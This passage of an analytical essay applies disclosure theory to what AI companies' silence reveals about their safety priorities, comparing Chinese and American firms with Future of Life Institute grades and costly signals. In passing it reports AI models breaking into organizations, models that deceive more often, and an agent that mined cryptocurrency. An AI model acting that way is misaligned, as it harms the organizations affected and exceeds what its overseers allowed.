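Now suppose that an AI company's safety priority is 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, that each level is equally likely, and that any company can prove its level for free. If every company kept quiet, the public would assume the average, 50. That silence can't last:

1. Companies at 75 and 100 gain by proving their level, so they speak. Those still silent are at 0, 25 or 50 and average 25.
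2. Companies at 50 now do better by speaking. Those still silent average 12.5.
3. Companies at 25 speak too, which leaves only the companies at 0.

The public therefore reads silence as 0. A company at 25 would have been better off if every company had stayed quiet, but it can't make the others do so.

The argument depends on four assumptions:

- The fact is verifiable. Anyone can weigh a diamond, but a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, to use Grossman's example, has given patients nothing to check.
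- Disclosure is free.
- The public knows that the company has the fact.
- The company may speak.

Under these assumptions, a vague statement helps the speaker little more than silence does. Grossman's buyer takes "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. When Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its Safety Center had "10+" people, such a buyer would have assumed it had exactly ten. That inference may be too harsh, since the employee who answered may just have been filling in a form.

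Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The seller reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. If a developer runs 20 safety tests, scored on the same scale, and publishes scores of 95, 91 and 88, readers who know there were 20 tests should assume that the other 17 scores were 88 or lower. In Milgrom's main model, the buyer can also check the claim "I have reported everything I know", which readers of a system card can't do.

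### Companies that cannot speak, or do not know

Suppose the law bars half of all companies from speaking, whatever their level, and the public can't tell which ones. Out of 100 companies, 50 must stay silent, and their average level is 50. The other 50 are free to speak, with ten at each level.

Free companies at 75 and 100 speak, as before. The 80 companies still silent average (50 × 50 + 10 × 0 + 10 × 25 + 10 × 50) ÷ 80, or about 41, so free companies at 50 speak too. The remaining 70 average (50 × 50 + 10 × 0 + 10 × 25) ÷ 70, or about 39. A free company at 25 does better by staying silent and being rated 39, so the unraveling stops.

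If the law bars nine in ten companies from speaking, only two at each level are free. The same steps then leave 94 silent companies, made up of the 90 that are barred, the two free companies at 0 and the two at 25. Their average is (90 × 50 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 25) ÷ 94, or about 48.

| Companies barred from speaking | Free companies that stay silent | How the public reads silence | Chance that a silent company is at 0 |
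|---|---|---|---|
| None | Those at 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Half | Those at 0 and 25 | 39 | 29% |
| Nine in ten | Those at 0 and 25 | 48 | 21% |

The public would have put a company at 50 before hearing anything, with a 20 percent chance that it was at 0. So when the law silences nine companies in ten, the public learns almost nothing from silence. If the public knew which companies the law bars from speaking, it could ignore their silence and conclude that any other silent company is at 0.

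Limits on what Chinese executives may say and some American contracts both make silence hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars the person who signs it from criticizing the company. Outsiders can't conclude from a signer's silence that the signer is content.

The arithmetic is the same if half the companies are free to speak but don't know their own level. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. In the version of his model that Smith teaches in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, some managers may have learned nothing and can't prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and pass as uninformed. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose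 tests are sometimes inconclusive. If the seller finds that the product is poor, he says nothing, and buyers take his silence for an inconclusive test.

AI companies often lack information about their own models, as Anthropic did about Claude's break-ins. A developer that reports no break-ins may therefore have had none, may not have looked for them, or may be hiding them.

Under the rates assumed earlier for research papers, a careful company publishes no serious flaw in 68.5 percent of cases and a careless one in 94 percent. Silence should therefore lower an observer's confidence that a company is careful from 50 to about 42 percent. In Dye's model, managers lack information by chance, but a developer can choose not to look for flaws. If outsiders learn that it never searched, they should hold that against it.

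A company can make its silence informative by fixing the disclosure rule in advance. If its contract with outside evaluators obliges them to announce every break-in within a week, a month without an announcement means they found none. Sawada and colleagues find a more surprising result in their work on deterrence. When a country is probably resolute and commits to a signaling rule before it knows how resolute it will be, its best rule is to take the costly action only if it turns out to be irresolute, so doing nothing signals resolve.

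### When proof is expensive

Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a cost of disclosure also stops the unraveling. Suppose that companies can be anywhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and that proof costs 20. If companies below some level *T* stay silent, the public reads silence as their average, *T*/2. A company exactly at *T* gets *T* − 20 by proving its level, and it must be indifferent between the two, so

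*T* − 20 = *T*/2,

which gives *T* = 40. Companies above 40 prove their level, and the public reads silence as 20. If proof costs 30, the threshold rises to 60 and silence means 30. At a cost of 50 or more nobody proves anything, and the public learns nothing from silence.

Verrecchia later showed that companies disclose more readily when their information is more precise. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) explains that withholding precise information hurts them more. A standard definition of safety staff would therefore make it more damaging for a company to withhold how many it has.

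The biggest drawback of disclosure is often what rivals learn. Smith points out that this drawback depends on whether good news for the company is also good news for its competitors. If a developer discovers that banks will pay extra for heavily tested models, it may keep quiet so that rivals don't follow. But if it has built a filter that rivals can't copy, it has good reason to announce it. The drawback can also shrink with time, as Zhu's slides, *Verrecchia (1983)*, suggest, so some silences are only delays. For example, a developer that has found a hole in its own security should fix it before telling the world.

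These models don't explain why companies volunteer bad news. Smith reports that managers do so more often than the theory predicts, perhaps because they want a reputation for frankness or fear lawsuits if they wait. Either motive could explain why AI companies announced some break-ins in 2026.

### Staying quiet from strength

A company might also keep quiet because it is so obviously good that it needs no proof. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too cool for school?*, call this countersignaling.

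Their example is a job applicant deciding whether to mention good school grades. Applicants are worth 400, 700 or 900 to the employer, and all but the weakest have good grades. The interviewer will also hear from a former boss, who praises the strongest applicants, criticizes the weakest, and praises the middling ones half the time. If the interviewer believes that only middling applicants mention their grades, a middling applicant who mentions them gets 700. One who keeps quiet has an even chance of being taken for a 900 or a 400, which averages 650, so a middling applicant does better by speaking. The strongest applicants get 900 by keeping quiet and would get only 700 by speaking. The weakest also keep quiet, provided that lying about grades would cost them at least 300, so the interviewer's belief is correct.

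The pattern still holds if the boss is wrong about the strongest and weakest applicants a quarter of the time, but the strongest applicants' gain from keeping quiet falls from 200 to 12.5. Feltovich and colleagues also tested the idea in an experiment. The strongest senders learned to stay quiet much of the time when receivers had outside information, but almost never stayed quiet when receivers had none.

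A quiet AI company would be countersignaling if it were so careful that it didn't need to boast. That requires an outside source that the company expects to speak well of it, as a job applicant might expect of a former boss. Outsiders have few such sources on how highly a company prioritizes safety. The Future of Life Institute's grades come closest, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which did not answer its survey, all failed. The grades are partly based on disclosure, so silence can affect them. Still, Anthropic has the best grade and is one of the most talkative companies, which is the opposite of countersignaling.

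### Withheld facts and withheld talk

A company that won't reveal a figure an auditor could confirm is withholding useful information, whereas one that never says "safety is our priority" is not, because a careless company could say that just as easily. Outsiders should therefore ask what a silent company could have proved, and pay little attention to how often its chief executive mentions safety.

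The earlier slogan example seems to contradict this. In it, 5 percent of careful firms and 10 percent of careless ones don't publish the slogan, so when a firm doesn't, an observer's confidence that it is careful should fall from 50 to 33 percent. But that fall depends entirely on a guessed five-point difference. Both types gain from publishing the slogan, so the few that don't may just have a quiet chief executive. If something unrelated to safety, such as a law or a custom, also kept half of all firms from publishing it, 52.5 percent of careful firms and 55 percent of careless ones would be silent. The observer's confidence should then fall only to about 49 percent.

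A company can't prove that it prioritizes safety the way a seller can prove a diamond's weight, but it could offer a guarantee. Grossman notes that buyers can't easily verify how well a manufacturer built a car, whereas anyone can see that it has broken down. In his model, buyers conclude that a seller who offers less than a full warranty is trying to mislead them. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate any organization that its models break into. Refusing would be weaker evidence than in Grossman's model, because break-ins depend partly on what users ask the models to do, while Grossman assumes that breakdowns depend only on the seller's quality.

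### Missing facts at American companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave no staff numbers in the institute's 2026 survey, though they could have counted their safety staff and no known law stopped them. However, nobody audits the answers, and publishing a number has drawbacks. As in Verrecchia's model, their silence suggests that the numbers were not impressive enough to be worth publishing, but not that they were close to zero. The silence also doesn't help rank the three companies, since all of them were silent.

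The survey shows only partial unraveling. Of the six companies in the earlier table of staff answers, three returned the survey in July 2025 and five in July 2026. Meta returned it for the first time and rose from sixth place to fourth, though other improvements probably helped. But Anthropic kept the best grade without giving a number. The institute's reviewers evidently did not assume the worst, as Grossman's buyers would have, so Anthropic had little reason to give one.

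xAI's silence is more telling, because the company had answered once. By reporting four safety staff in July 2025, it had shown that it could count them and was willing to publish the number, so an outsider can reasonably suspect that the team had not grown into something worth advertising. xAI may also have learned that an honest low number attracts ridicule. Meanwhile Musk agreed publicly with Amodei's call to slow down and signed the White House Accord. An observer who counted statements about safety would think better of xAI than one who looked for missing facts.

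Anthropic disclosed that safety research received 6 percent of its research computing power, which gives any rival with a higher share a reason to publish its own figure. OpenAI gave no amount when it described its spending on monitorability in October. This is some evidence that its share is not higher, though OpenAI may define safety research differently.

Anthropic left its spending on safety research out of its draft prospectus. The unraveling argument assumes that the whole audience agrees on what counts as good news, but investors may not welcome heavy spending on safety. A company could therefore leave the figure out because it was high or because it was low, which makes the omission hard to interpret.

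Google DeepMind's silence is harder to excuse. The institute could not establish which body inside the company, if any, can halt a launch without its executives' agreement. Google must know the answer, and could publish it with almost no effort and without giving away a trade secret. OpenAI has been more open, even though its arrangement is unflattering: its leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, a power the institute advised it to end. Readers who criticize OpenAI for this should assume that Google's executives have the same power until Google names a body that can stop them.

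## Whether Chinese silence and American emphasis reveal different priorities

Google has left out one fact that it could easily publish, but Chinese executives leave out most of a subject. They rarely say in public that advanced AI might escape human control or kill people on a vast scale, while several American executives say so regularly. Many listeners conclude that Chinese companies care less about safety. The reasoning has three premises:

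1. Chinese executives say less than American ones about severe AI risk.
2. Both groups are equally free to speak and gain equally by speaking.
3. Executives talk about safety roughly as much as their companies prioritize it.

If all three were true, Chinese companies would give safety lower priority. If one is false, the conclusion may still be true, but it needs other evidence.

### What the executives have said

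In *China is scared of AI*, Kyle Chan quotes Altman writing in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and observes that the founders of Chinese AI companies do not talk this way. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking developers to pause for six months, and in July he announced xAI. That May, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. All four backed a slower pace in September 2026.

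Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek gave two long interviews to a Chinese business outlet in 2023 and 2024, mostly about research and open source, and has made few public remarks since. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal and presented it as an opportunity.

In January 2026 Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, shared a stage in Beijing with Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models. ChinaTalk's abridged translation, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, introduces the event as a discussion of open source, business software and how to get Chinese researchers to take more risks on new ideas, and does not include the dangers of AI among the highlights.

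The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, collected Chinese warnings about AI in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The collection quotes the president, the premier, diplomats and several scientists but no head of an AI company, although MIRI would surely have been glad to include one.

Some people at Chinese AI companies have raised concerns publicly, however. Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, signed the October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk did not sign it. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that he was positive about the technology but feared its effect on society. Reuters reported that he expected AI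 to threaten many jobs within five to ten years, but he was not warning of extinction.

Tang has said the most. On 11 July 2026 he sent Z.ai's staff a letter, printed in full in ifeng.com's *智谱创始人唐杰发内部信* (2026). He named four priorities for the next two years and wrote that he most wanted to stress safety. Z.ai planned to spend on the order of ten billion, presumably yuan (about $1.4 billion), on mechanistic interpretability, which traces a model's decisions to its internal workings. He also wrote that research on controlling superintelligence must advance in step with superintelligence itself.

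Ten billion yuan would be a large sum for Z.ai, nearly six times the roughly 1.7 billion yuan a year its model platform was earning in March. But the letter is cheap talk until Z.ai spends the money. Z.ai later raised $5 billion and, according to OhmyNews' *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가*, earmarked it for its next GLM model, a fully self-training system and computing infrastructure. The list did not include interpretability. Self-training was another of Tang's four priorities, and he wants it to free AI's progress from the physical limits of human engineers.

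Tang's later remarks show different levels of concern about safety. OhmyNews quotes him as saying that until a model reaches true general intelligence, the safety that people are discussing may still be a low-level problem. In November, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026), he called AI that improves its own development a critical path to general intelligence and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight. Someone counting statements could classify him as worried or relaxed, depending on which month's remarks they counted.

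Western executives can also be quiet or dismissive. In 2017 Zuckerberg called people who drum up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible", and Mensch dismisses his rivals' warnings as marketing. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI.

### Replies to the September calls

Most heads of Chinese companies did not respond publicly to Amodei's first essay. Press reports of the Chinese reaction quote officials, state newspapers, scholars and one DeepSeek engineer, Liu Shengyu, who writes the low-level code that makes models run fast. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the day after the essay, Liu wrote on his personal blog that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI openly and cheaply. He also wrote that AI would soon match his own work, and that he had no choice but to join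 the "cruel arms race" because if he slowed down, other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway. Karnofsky made a similar argument for dropping Anthropic's promise to pause.

Two senior Chinese scientists, neither of whom runs an AI company, replied in December at a forum in Hong Kong. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs a laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. But Gao also said restrictions should target systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, a concern close to Amodei's. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

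Some journalists treated new Chinese models as China's answer to American calls for restraint. Ten Chinese companies released 16 models in September, by Nikkei's count, and NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* took this as a sign that they had little interest in slowing down. But United Daily News' *不聽美企喊放慢？* (2026), which relays the same Nikkei report, also gives figures for language models alone. Eight Chinese companies released 39 in the first nine months of 2026, while American companies released 59, even though some of their chiefs were calling for restraint.

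On average, Chinese executives say less about severe risk than American executives do, but the gap is much smaller between Z.ai and Meta than between DeepSeek and Anthropic.

### Freedom to speak

In February 2025 Reuters reported, citing a person familiar with official thinking, that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval and had asked its founder, Liang, to keep a low profile. A founder under such an instruction would stay quiet whether or not he was worried about safety. However, the report relies on a single anonymous source and concerns one company. Z.ai's founder was evidently able to write to his staff at length about superintelligence and let the press publish it.

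Liu's blog post shows an employee censoring himself. He imagined a future in which AI raises everyone's standard of living and society moves toward communism, but stopped there because he feared the rest would be censored. He then attacked Anthropic without any such worry.

The danger of AI is not a forbidden subject in China. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control", and the computer scientist Andrew Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. An executive could have repeated either remark safely. Agreeing with Amodei was much harder, as a list of dates in OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가* makes clear:

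- On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and the maker of Kimi, of copying American models on an industrial scale.
- On 12 September, Amodei's essay, besides calling for a slower pace, asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China and to crack down on distillation.
- On 13 September, the state newspaper Global Times attacked the essay.
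- On 14 September, the foreign ministry said that spreading threat narratives served nobody's interests.

Musk could write "Dario is right" without losing anything. A Chinese executive who wrote the same would have endorsed an essay that proposed cutting off his own company's chips, and would have contradicted the state press. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) argued that the American companies wanted to protect their market dominance, since they were still adding computing power, launching models and preparing to list their shares. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua University researcher, made a milder argument in 联合早报's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义*, saying that the two countries agree on the need for safety but disagree about who writes the rules and how safety relates to development. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the consultancy Trivium,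 says in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes the risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

Political pressure can make silence much weaker evidence of a company's priorities. In the earlier example, eight in ten leading companies that give safety high priority would warn of catastrophe, as would six in ten of the others. An observer who is 50 percent confident that a company gives safety high priority should therefore drop to 33 percent if it stays silent. Now suppose that political pressure stops nine in ten of the Chinese executives who would otherwise have warned. Then 92 percent of the companies that give safety high priority and 94 percent of the others would be silent, and the observer's confidence should fall only to 49 percent.

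The pressure may be easing. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down. A Chinese executive who repeats the warning now risks less than he would have in September, so continued silence should count slightly more against his company. But a new warning should also count slightly less in the company's favor, because he may only be following the Party.

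### What speaking is worth

Chinese executives would also gain less than American ones from warning about catastrophe. An American chief executive has employees, legislators and donors who want to hear about it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to help pace the industry, according to Hajdari's *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent safety work in China has basically no money, and that a graduate who worries about AI risk is still expected to find a "real" job eventually. A Chinese company that advertised its caution would therefore attract few extra recruits.

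A Chinese company's most important audience is the state, whose security officials have different fears. In an essay on the dangers of AI published on 13 September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, put deepfakes, influence operations and other threats to social stability first, then cyber threats, and did not mention human extinction (Thorbecke, *AI armageddon looks different from China*). A company that wanted to please officials would do better to talk about data leaks than about superintelligence.

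Some Chinese executives make a safety claim that a count of catastrophe warnings would miss. Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies* covers a memo in which Tang wrote that real security comes from sharing and public oversight rather than from closed technology. This claim suits a company that gives its models away, just as warnings about dangerous models suit companies that sell supervised access to them, so neither reveals much about priorities.

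Distance from the frontier is another innocent reason for silence. An executive who thinks his own models are years from being dangerous has little to warn about. Chan says that Chinese companies, with less computing power, believe the point at which AI rapidly improves itself is still far off. Mint's *China AI Leaders Warn of Widening Gap With US* reports that at the Beijing event in January, Lin put the chance that any Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 percent, and Tang said the gap "may actually be widening".

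This explanation has become weaker. Hajdari cites a Stanford finding that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from more than 1,300 points on a performance scale in May 2023 to 39 in March 2026. If Anthropic is right that GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos at exploiting software flaws, Z.ai already has something to warn about. But the gap could grow again. According to etnet, a Hong Kong financial news site, Reuters reported in November that American chip limits and defenses against distillation might delay Z.ai's next flagship model until early 2027 or later and Moonshot's until about the middle of that year.

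### Rules in place of promises

An American company may volunteer a safety claim because nobody has to approve its model in advance. In China, most new public-facing models must be registered and pass a series of tests before release. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* calls this a fundamental difference between the two systems, since many Chinese safeguards do not depend on what companies promise. If the regulator has already tested a model, the developer has less need to persuade anyone at home that it is safe.

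The government has begun to consider risks beyond content. On 14 September a standards committee released version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers autonomous cyberattacks and has a separate section on AI agents listing nine risks, from design to final output. OhmyNews reports that the framework has no legal force or deadline, but that the internet regulator uses it to classify risks when companies register their models. An agent that can operate other software gets a much stricter review than a chatbot that only writes text.

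According to Hajdari, the reviews do not cover changes a developer makes after release. She also cites industry observers who say many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on making their models more capable. Officials can still intervene later. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a hypothetical response to a rogue AI in which Beijing shuts it down, cuts off the internet and detains those responsible. That would not help much with an open model, because people outside China would already have copies of the weights.

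China and California both require some incident reporting, though it is sometimes counted as another Chinese advantage. Since November 2025, network operators in China have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. That duty evidently does not cover everything Gong wants reported, since he was still urging mandatory reporting of AI incidents in December 2026. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

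Regulation may explain why Chinese executives say little, but it doesn't show that their companies would be careful without it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the grades of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected the Chinese regulatory environment. They called a strategy of leaving highly advanced AI entirely to government guidance "complete passivity."

### The missing safety frameworks

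Limits on speech do not explain why Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published a safety framework by the summer of 2026. A company can publish a framework without giving interviews, and all three already publish technical reports. Most of the American frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, predate California's legal requirement to publish one.

A defender of the Chinese companies could answer that in China the state decides when a model is too dangerous to release. A company that announced its own red lines might seem to claim the regulator's authority, or might commit itself to a threshold that officials later contradict. The December 2024 Chinese commitments include no red lines, which fits this explanation.

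Suppose that 60 percent of careful companies and 30 percent of careless ones would voluntarily publish a framework. An observer who is 50 percent confident that a company is careful should then lower that to 36 percent if the company has no published framework. If half of the Chinese companies that would have published hold back because of the state's role, the observer should lower it only to 45 percent. The missing frameworks are therefore somewhat stronger evidence than the missing speeches.

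This discount applies less to Z.ai than to Alibaba or DeepSeek, because Z.ai promised a framework in Seoul and must have thought then that Beijing would allow one. Mistral also broke that promise, though it doesn't answer to a Chinese regulator.

DeepSeek and Alibaba have less excuse for not publishing results from dangerous-capability tests. Testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, and a company that publishes weights can't withdraw them if a later test finds a dangerous capability. The companies may have run such tests privately, but their users would want the results.

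### Whether talk tracks conduct

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest attempt to compare what the companies do. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence until 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains, partly through a 35-question survey. Each of the seven reviewers gave letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise, judged the companies against fixed standards, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

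| Company | Overall score | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | D |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | C- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies average 0.74, a gap of about one full grade. The gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is twice as wide.

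Within the American group, the link between how much executives warn about AI and how their companies are graded depends almost entirely on where Musk is ranked. Suppose an observer ranks the five chief executives by how much they warn, with Amodei first, then Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg. The rank correlation with their companies' scores, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, is 0.9. But Musk was warning about AI before Anthropic existed, and if the observer puts him first and leaves the others in order, the correlation drops to 0. In December 2025, xAI and DeepSeek both had a D, though Musk is among the most outspoken founders in the industry and DeepSeek's founder is the quietest.

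The institute itself called stated commitments an "unreliable proxy" for actual practice because reassuring messages from leaders at three of the companies diverged from their commercial conduct and lobbying.

### How far to trust the index

The Future of Life Institute is an advocacy group that organized both the 2023 letter asking for a pause and the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Its 37 indicators include whether a company endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's own survey. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, yet xAI received a failing grade. The institute also gave the reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation, and one of the seven reviewers was Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing.

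A bigger problem is that companies score higher for disclosure itself. One indicator in the information sharing domain is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. The index therefore partly measures talk, which makes it weaker evidence that talk matches conduct. The direct effect is small. If the reviewers weighted everything evenly, this indicator would make up one sixtieth of the overall score, and leaving out the whole information sharing domain hardly changes the gap between the American and Chinese averages.

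The indirect effect is much larger, because reviewers judge risk assessment, frameworks and governance mainly from what companies publish. A company that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing about it gets almost the same grade as one that doesn't test them. The institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice and that it can't verify the companies' claims.

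The current harms domain depends least on a company's willingness to talk. It covers benchmark results, protections for users, safety incidents and military use. When the letter grades are converted to numbers, the American companies average about 1.5 in this domain and the Chinese ones about 1.4. Z.ai and Alibaba both score higher than Meta and xAI. These averages are approximate because the letter grades are rounded.

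This near tie suggests that much of the overall gap comes from what the companies publish about their precautions. That gap would exist whether Chinese companies took fewer precautions or took the same ones and wrote less about them. The tie does not prove that the companies' priorities are equal. Chinese law requires labels on AI-generated content and pushes companies to train their models to refuse forbidden requests, both of which help in this domain. Benchmarks also measure competence as much as priority, and the institute treats them as a minimum.

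### Costly signals by company

The companies' costly signals are better evidence than speeches or grades. The table leaves out Moonshot and MiniMax, which the institute does not grade and which have thinner records.

| Company | Staff or computing power | Time or sales given up | Damaging disclosures | Pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Gave safety 6 percent of research computing power in one week | Held Mythos back for about four months | Searched its own records and reported break-ins | Dropped its promise to pause |
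| OpenAI | Reportedly never delivered its promised 20 percent | Canceled GPT-6.1 Astra | Said that the canceled model deceived more often | May relax its rules if a rival takes more risk |
| Google DeepMind | Gives no figure | Has announced no delay | Reported break-ins only after a newspaper asked | Makes some measures depend on rivals |
| Meta | Names teams but gives no number | Delayed a Muse model | Acknowledged a break-in and blamed a testing setup | Counts a risk as critical only if its model is unique |
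| xAI | Reported four safety staff, then stopped answering | Has announced no delay | Reported that Grok 4.1 was more deceptive | Released a model that exceeded its own limit on lying |
| Z.ai | Reported ten or more safety staff | Released GLM-5.3 in stages | Gave no details of its final safety tests | Has not published the framework it promised |
| Alibaba | Gives no figure | Has announced no delay | Revealed that its agent mined cryptocurrency | Signed the Chinese commitments |
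| DeepSeek | Gives no figure | Delayed a model because of trouble with chips | Described how it reduces reward hacking | Signed the Chinese commitments |

The clearest difference is in the time and sales companies have given up for safety. No Chinese company in the table is known to have given up as much revenue for this reason as Anthropic or OpenAI, though Z.ai's staged release comes closest. If a Chinese company had held back a flagship model for four months without announcing it, customers and rivals would probably have noticed.

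Part of this difference may come from resources. Lin said in January that American computing power might be 10 to 100 times China's. If Anthropic used $270 million to $540 million worth of computing power on safety research in the first half of 2026, as estimated earlier, a company with a tenth of its computing power that gave safety the same share would have used $27 million to $54 million worth. Its record would look much weaker even if it was just as willing to make sacrifices.

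Anthropic and OpenAI have still made more visible sacrifices for safety than any of the Chinese companies, and none of the objections removes that difference. It doesn't extend to the rest of the American industry. Google DeepMind is ahead of the Chinese companies mainly in published research and testing, Meta has a modest lead, and xAI looks more like DeepSeek than like Anthropic, despite what Musk has said. The chief executives' statements add almost nothing to this comparison. Z.ai could change its position fairly easily by publishing the framework it promised in Seoul and reporting each year how much of Tang's ten billion it has spent.
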